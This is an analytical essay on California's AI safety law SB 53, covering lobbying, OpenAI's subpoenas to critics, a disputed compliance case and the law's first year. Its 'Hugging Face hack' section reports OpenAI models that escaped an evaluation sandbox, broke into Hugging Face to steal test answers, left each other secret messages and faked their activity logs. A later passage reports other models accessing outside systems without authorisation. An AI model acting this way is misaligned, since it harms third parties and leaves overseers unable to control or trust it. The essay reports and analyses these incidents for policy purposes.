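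Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, roughly 500 times the Chamber's spending. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one to fight AI laws nationwide, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* (2025), a newsletter from a group that campaigns against large technology companies.

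Mowshowitz held OpenAI responsible for Leading the Future because the Wall Street Journal had reported that the fund was partly the idea of Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief. He wrote that it would be "one thing" if Brockman had merely contributed. Lapowsky also reports that Lehane had input into the fund's creation, and cites a report that he advises it informally. These reports are enough to connect Lehane with the fund, though the donation on record is Brockman's, not OpenAI's.

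Mowshowitz describes the fund's aims less precisely. By October he was calling it an organisation against all AI regulation "of any kind, anywhere, for any reason". Lapowsky describes a narrower aim, to resist a patchwork of state laws and keep their advocates out of office. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, so it was willing to attack a legislator over a safety bill, but a group that opposes state laws could still accept a federal one.

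### The subpoenas

The most serious accusation concerned OpenAI's treatment of Encode, the small advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a for-profit company. Encode had supported some of Musk's arguments in an amicus brief, which an outsider submits to help the court. In August 2025, while the Legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Fortune (2025) reported that a sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

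Mowshowitz covered this briefly in September, when he believed OpenAI was asking only about links to Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed the bill, so as not to distract from it, and gave a fuller account on 10 October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded by publishing the requests, and Mowshowitz reproduced all nine in *OpenAI #15* (2025).

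Six of the requests concerned Musk, other named parties such as Meta and the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI risk), or bids to buy OpenAI. The other three had no such limit and covered documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, all documents about OpenAI's governance or changes to it, and all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin objected and refused to hand over private communications. He said OpenAI never replied to the objection.

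Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, received a similar subpoena at home in Oklahoma, as did the group. OpenAI asked for all the group's funding sources and everything the group had on OpenAI's governance and investors. Johnston said that in practice this meant a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring. Neither he nor the Midas Project had taken part in Musk's case. This subpoena did not mention SB 53, so it is evidence of how OpenAI treated critics of its restructuring, not evidence about the bill.

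Kwon defended the subpoenas as "a routine step in litigation". He said Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He described requests for "all" documents as standard language that lawyers would later negotiate down, and said the deputy was working as an ordinary process server and had called ahead. Kwon also maintained that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered comments on harmonising it with other standards.

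That last claim is true only in a literal sense, and Mowshowitz thought it absurd. Lehane's letter did not ask Newsom to veto the bill, but it asked for an exemption that would have removed most of the bill's effect on OpenAI.

Kwon had a better case for asking about Musk. In April 2025 OpenAI had filed counterclaims (OpenAI's answer to Musk's lawsuit, 2025) accusing Musk of a campaign against the company through press attacks, harassing legal claims and a sham bid for its assets. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later collaborated with several of the subpoenaed groups, accepted that these counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to relevant information from third parties, provided its requests were well founded and narrow. Musk did not fund Encode, but Lapowsky notes that Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded in the past.

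None of this explains the request about SB 53. OpenAI could have asked for any communications with Musk about the bill, and Calvin could have answered that there were none. Instead it asked for everything about the bill, "including" anything involving Musk. Kwon's point about negotiation might explain why a lawyer would write "all", but OpenAI still chose to ask about legislation that would regulate it. Page also pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding, and that three other subpoenaed groups had filed no brief in the case. All of them had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

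### What can be said about motive

Calvin believed that OpenAI had used the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The breadth and timing of the requests were consistent with that explanation, but also with others. Page thought the subpoenas were either deliberate intimidation or a fishing expedition. The journalist Timothy Lee, who had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases, suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post, who had recently answered a similarly broad subpoena, thought such demands were fairly ordinary and usually met with a blunt refusal. The commenter thought it would have been a stronger sign of bad faith if OpenAI had pressed the matter after Calvin refused, which it apparently did not do.

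Mowshowitz wrote that lawyers often escalate wildly when nobody restrains them, and that he would not have made the episode "that big a deal" if Kwon had apologised and given that explanation. He had also been prepared to sympathise with OpenAI if it sincerely believed Musk was behind its critics and asked only about Musk. He lost that sympathy after reading the full text of the requests, and Kwon's defence persuaded him that OpenAI would treat such subpoenas as normal practice in future. That inference is sound, since Kwon, a senior executive, had publicly endorsed the tactic. But his defence came two months after the subpoenas and is weak evidence of why OpenAI sent them.

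Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, dissented publicly. "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career," he wrote, "this doesn’t seem great." He warned against actions that make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", but did not give his opinion of SB 53. Mowshowitz praised him for speaking out. He disagreed with people who thought Achiam's fear for his job also reflected badly on OpenAI, because he thought it reasonable for companies to expect employees not to air internal disputes without permission.

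Mowshowitz had weaker evidence for blaming Lehane for the subpoenas. OpenAI told Lapowsky that its legal team, not Lehane, runs discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side demands documents. Lehane has said in a talk that people who attack you should pay "some type of price", at least by having their backers and motives exposed. The subpoenas would fit that approach, but this is far from proof that he ordered them.

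Part of Mowshowitz's case against Lehane was also wrong. He wrote that Lehane had invented the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" to dismiss the allegations about Bill Clinton and Monica Lewinsky, and he treated OpenAI's suspicions about its critics as more of the same. A reader corrected him. Hillary Clinton seems to have been the first to use the phrase in this sense, in a 1998 interview. People cite a 1995 memo by Lehane as the source, but it does not contain the phrase. The memo predates Clinton's relationship with Lewinsky and is about how conspiracy theories about the Clintons spread. The mistake is common, and Lapowsky repeats it, but correcting it leaves Mowshowitz with less reason to see Lehane's conduct as a lifelong habit.

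Mowshowitz said he would be about 50% less concerned about the incident, even if Lehane stayed, if OpenAI admitted that its lawyers had overstepped and promised to prevent a repeat. The statement would have to come soon and from its chief executive, Sam Altman. Firing Lehane would improve his opinion of the company substantially. His precedent was from 2024, when OpenAI quickly backed down after Daniel Kokotajlo revealed that it had threatened departing employees' equity to stop them criticising the company. One reader, who thought Altman's earlier apologies had changed nothing inside the company, asked why another should count for so much. The question is fair, and a promise to stop would count for more if OpenAI also said which requests it should never have made.

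## Has the law's first year borne out the argument?

Mowshowitz expected SB 53 to cost companies little and to help California regulate AI better later. Eleven months after the law took effect, his prediction about cost has held up fairly well, but the one about later regulation has held up less well. When OpenAI's models hacked another company in the summer of 2026, state officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to tell them.

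### Cost and compliance

Opponents warned that the bill would slow AI development or drive companies out of California, but there is little sign of either so far. Anthropic and OpenAI released major models on the same day in February. Later in the year, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Musk's Grok models, all released major models within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI was still based in San Francisco in July, and in August it asked the state for stricter rules. Some company may have quietly delayed a product, or a start-up may have settled elsewhere, but a heavy burden on the largest developers would have been easy to notice.

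The law largely lets developers decide how much paperwork to produce. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a post from shortly after the February releases, Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had published a 212-page system card for its new model and about 50 more pages on the risk of sabotage. OpenAI's card was 33 pages.

OpenAI reported serious costs in 2026 but attributed them to its own new safeguards. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said that securing the training and testing of its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also paused some internal work on a model called Astra until it had stronger security controls. If OpenAI's safety framework required that pause, SB 53 made that commitment enforceable, but OpenAI had chosen to make it.

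A law also places little burden on companies that ignore it, and it is unclear how many have complied with SB 53. The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by failing to publish transparency reports. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

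### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project had made a more detailed accusation in February, saying that OpenAI broke its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could make large-scale cyberattacks much easier, but could not rule it out. For models at that level, the framework called for safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

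OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said that its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy, and that it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies.

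Mowshowitz thought OpenAI appeared to have broken the law. He found the original wording clear, as did Calvin of Encode. He also argued that OpenAI was in violation even under its own reading, because it had treated the model as High in cybersecurity when it could not rule that out, and it could not rule out a high level of autonomy either. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on the disputed sentence. OpenAI could answer that its proxy tests were good enough to rule out a high level of autonomy, so much depends on their quality. Mowshowitz called them "clearly inadequate". The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

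The law's good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI, because it covers what a company says, not whether it follows its framework.

Mowshowitz thought the case showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of SB 53. Critics could now hold OpenAI to its framework, and "appears to have broken the law" is easier to explain to the public than a breach of a voluntary policy. But in his view, the law was punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them, while a developer with a weaker framework would have had less to break. He also thought the fines were too small to matter, and wrote that if money were the only concern, he would not have delayed the release "by even a day" to avoid them.

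OpenAI's response somewhat supports the worry that companies will weaken their promises once those promises are enforceable. The company said it would make its narrower reading explicit in future versions of the framework. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, in the Future of Life Institute's latest ranking of AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. Either competition or legal caution could explain this. SB 53 does not prevent such changes.

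The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. A week later Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability programme, Reuters reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He has since opened an investigation into OpenAI over the summer's hack. But in the statement reported in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he mentioned consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, not SB 53. He does not appear to have sued or fined anyone under SB 53.

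In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The Codex case fits that prediction. Outsiders could accuse OpenAI largely because it had published both the promise and its explanation for not applying it.

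### The Hugging Face hack

The law's incident rules faced a harder test in July. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off and the models confined to an isolated environment without internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

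Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the statute's four kinds of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, and nobody was hurt, so only the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, could apply.

Arnold and Llerena thought one could argue that the models had deceived OpenAI, and had done so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to provoke an escape or an attack on a real company, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The law also requires that the incident demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which was harder to show. Better autonomous hacking raises the risk of a catastrophe, but so do most improvements in AI, and this incident fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in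 damage.

At the August hearing Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The evidence of deception became stronger later that month, when the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Falsifying logs looks much more like deceiving a developer than escaping a sandbox does. The state's reading is defensible, since the increase in catastrophic risk would still be open to dispute, but demanding a report would not have been absurd.

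Other cases also fell outside the rules. Mission Local reports that models from Anthropic and Meta accessed outside systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May.

Arnold and Llerena point out that a report becomes mandatory only after someone establishes that a model was deceptive and that the risk of catastrophe has risen, but officials need reports to find out such things. Even a mandatory report would have given the state little information, since the law requires little more than the date and a short summary.

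The public therefore depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. An auditor with a legal right of access might have examined more, though the audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would have started too late to help. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

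### What the state has learned

Officials may have learned useful things from SB 53, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that incident reports and summaries of internal use are exempt from public records requests. The first anonymised digest is not due until 2027.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer, describes the law's purpose favourably. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm, and SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. One co-author, Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic, so the report is not a detached assessment. Singer and his co-authors call the law "a critical first step", but also want California to strengthen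 its system for evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They treat basic questions as still unsettled, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should triage incidents.

The Carnegie report says that the approach empowers government to verify what companies claim. On the evidence of 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation were closer to the truth about SB 53 itself. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report while at Oxford, is now at the Office of Emergency Services, which is at least one small sign of growing expertise.

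*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Mowshowitz made a similar argument in June 2025. He wanted transparency largely because it could lead to better rules, and California is now considering some. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

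But alarm about rogue models prompted that order, and the alarm came mainly from incidents that SB 53 had not required companies to disclose. The stronger regulation Mowshowitz hoped for may arrive, though not by the route he described. SB 53 still helped by giving California a reporting rule before the hack. Legislators could ask why the hack fell outside that rule, and they now have a specific definition to fix.

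### Have the new audit laws filled the gap?

Newsom also signed two laws on AI audits in September. Neither requires developers to undergo audits, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations that developers may choose to hire for audits. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant to liability but does not settle it. AB 1405 requires auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

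| Measure | Must developers undergo audits? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as of July 2025 | Yes, every year, on compliance with their own protocols | From 2030 |
| SB 813 | No | Criteria for approving auditors due by 1 May 2027 |
| AB 1405 | No | Auditors register from 2029 |
| State recommendations of November 2026 | Yes, throughout training, development and deployment | Needs legislation |

The two laws may help create a supply of competent auditors, which a later mandate would need. But they do not restore the check that SB 53 lost, because a developer with something to hide can decline to hire an auditor.

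The November recommendations would go much further than the lost audits. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, expand incident reporting and be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that an earlier date generally requires a two-thirds vote or some special route.

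### Other states and Washington

New York's amendment aligning the RAISE Act with SB 53 became law in March 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Some differences remain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and lets regulators write detailed rules. Of the two laws, only California's protects whistleblowers.

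Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which defines a critical safety incident exactly as the California and New York laws do. In copying one another, the states may have copied a mistake, because the Hugging Face hack arguably fell outside all three laws.

The federal government has opposed state rules, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. In December 2025, Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in objecting to a possible attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). A Justice Department task force also targets California's AI laws, among others. These federal efforts have not yet displaced SB 53.

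In February 2026 the White House urged Utah to abandon an AI bill, HB 286, partly because it resembled SB 53. Mowshowitz called this "exactly backwards" in *AI #156 Part 2*. He described SB 53 as so mild that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, found it potentially acceptable as a national standard. He argued that if the administration was really worried about a patchwork of state laws, it should have welcomed a near copy of SB 53. He did accept one objection, to the bill's requirement for quarterly reports to Utah, because nobody should want companies to file separate reports in 50 states.

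By late July there was a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #179 Part 2* that it was at its core a national version of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with an added emergency shutdown power. He had not read it in full and reserved judgement. But the bill would permanently override state laws and leave enforcement to a single official at the Commerce Department, so nobody could enforce it if that official was not interested. He would want a lot in return for accepting those terms.

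He also complained that the bill did not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any set level, which SB 53 does not do either. Still, his 2026 posts do not show a change of mind about the California law, which he had always defended as modest. He had become blunter about penalties. In the same July post, he supported a separate federal bill that would require developers to be able to shut their models down, but thought that even that bill's fines of around $20 million a day would be "highly affordable" for a company that wanted to keep its model running.
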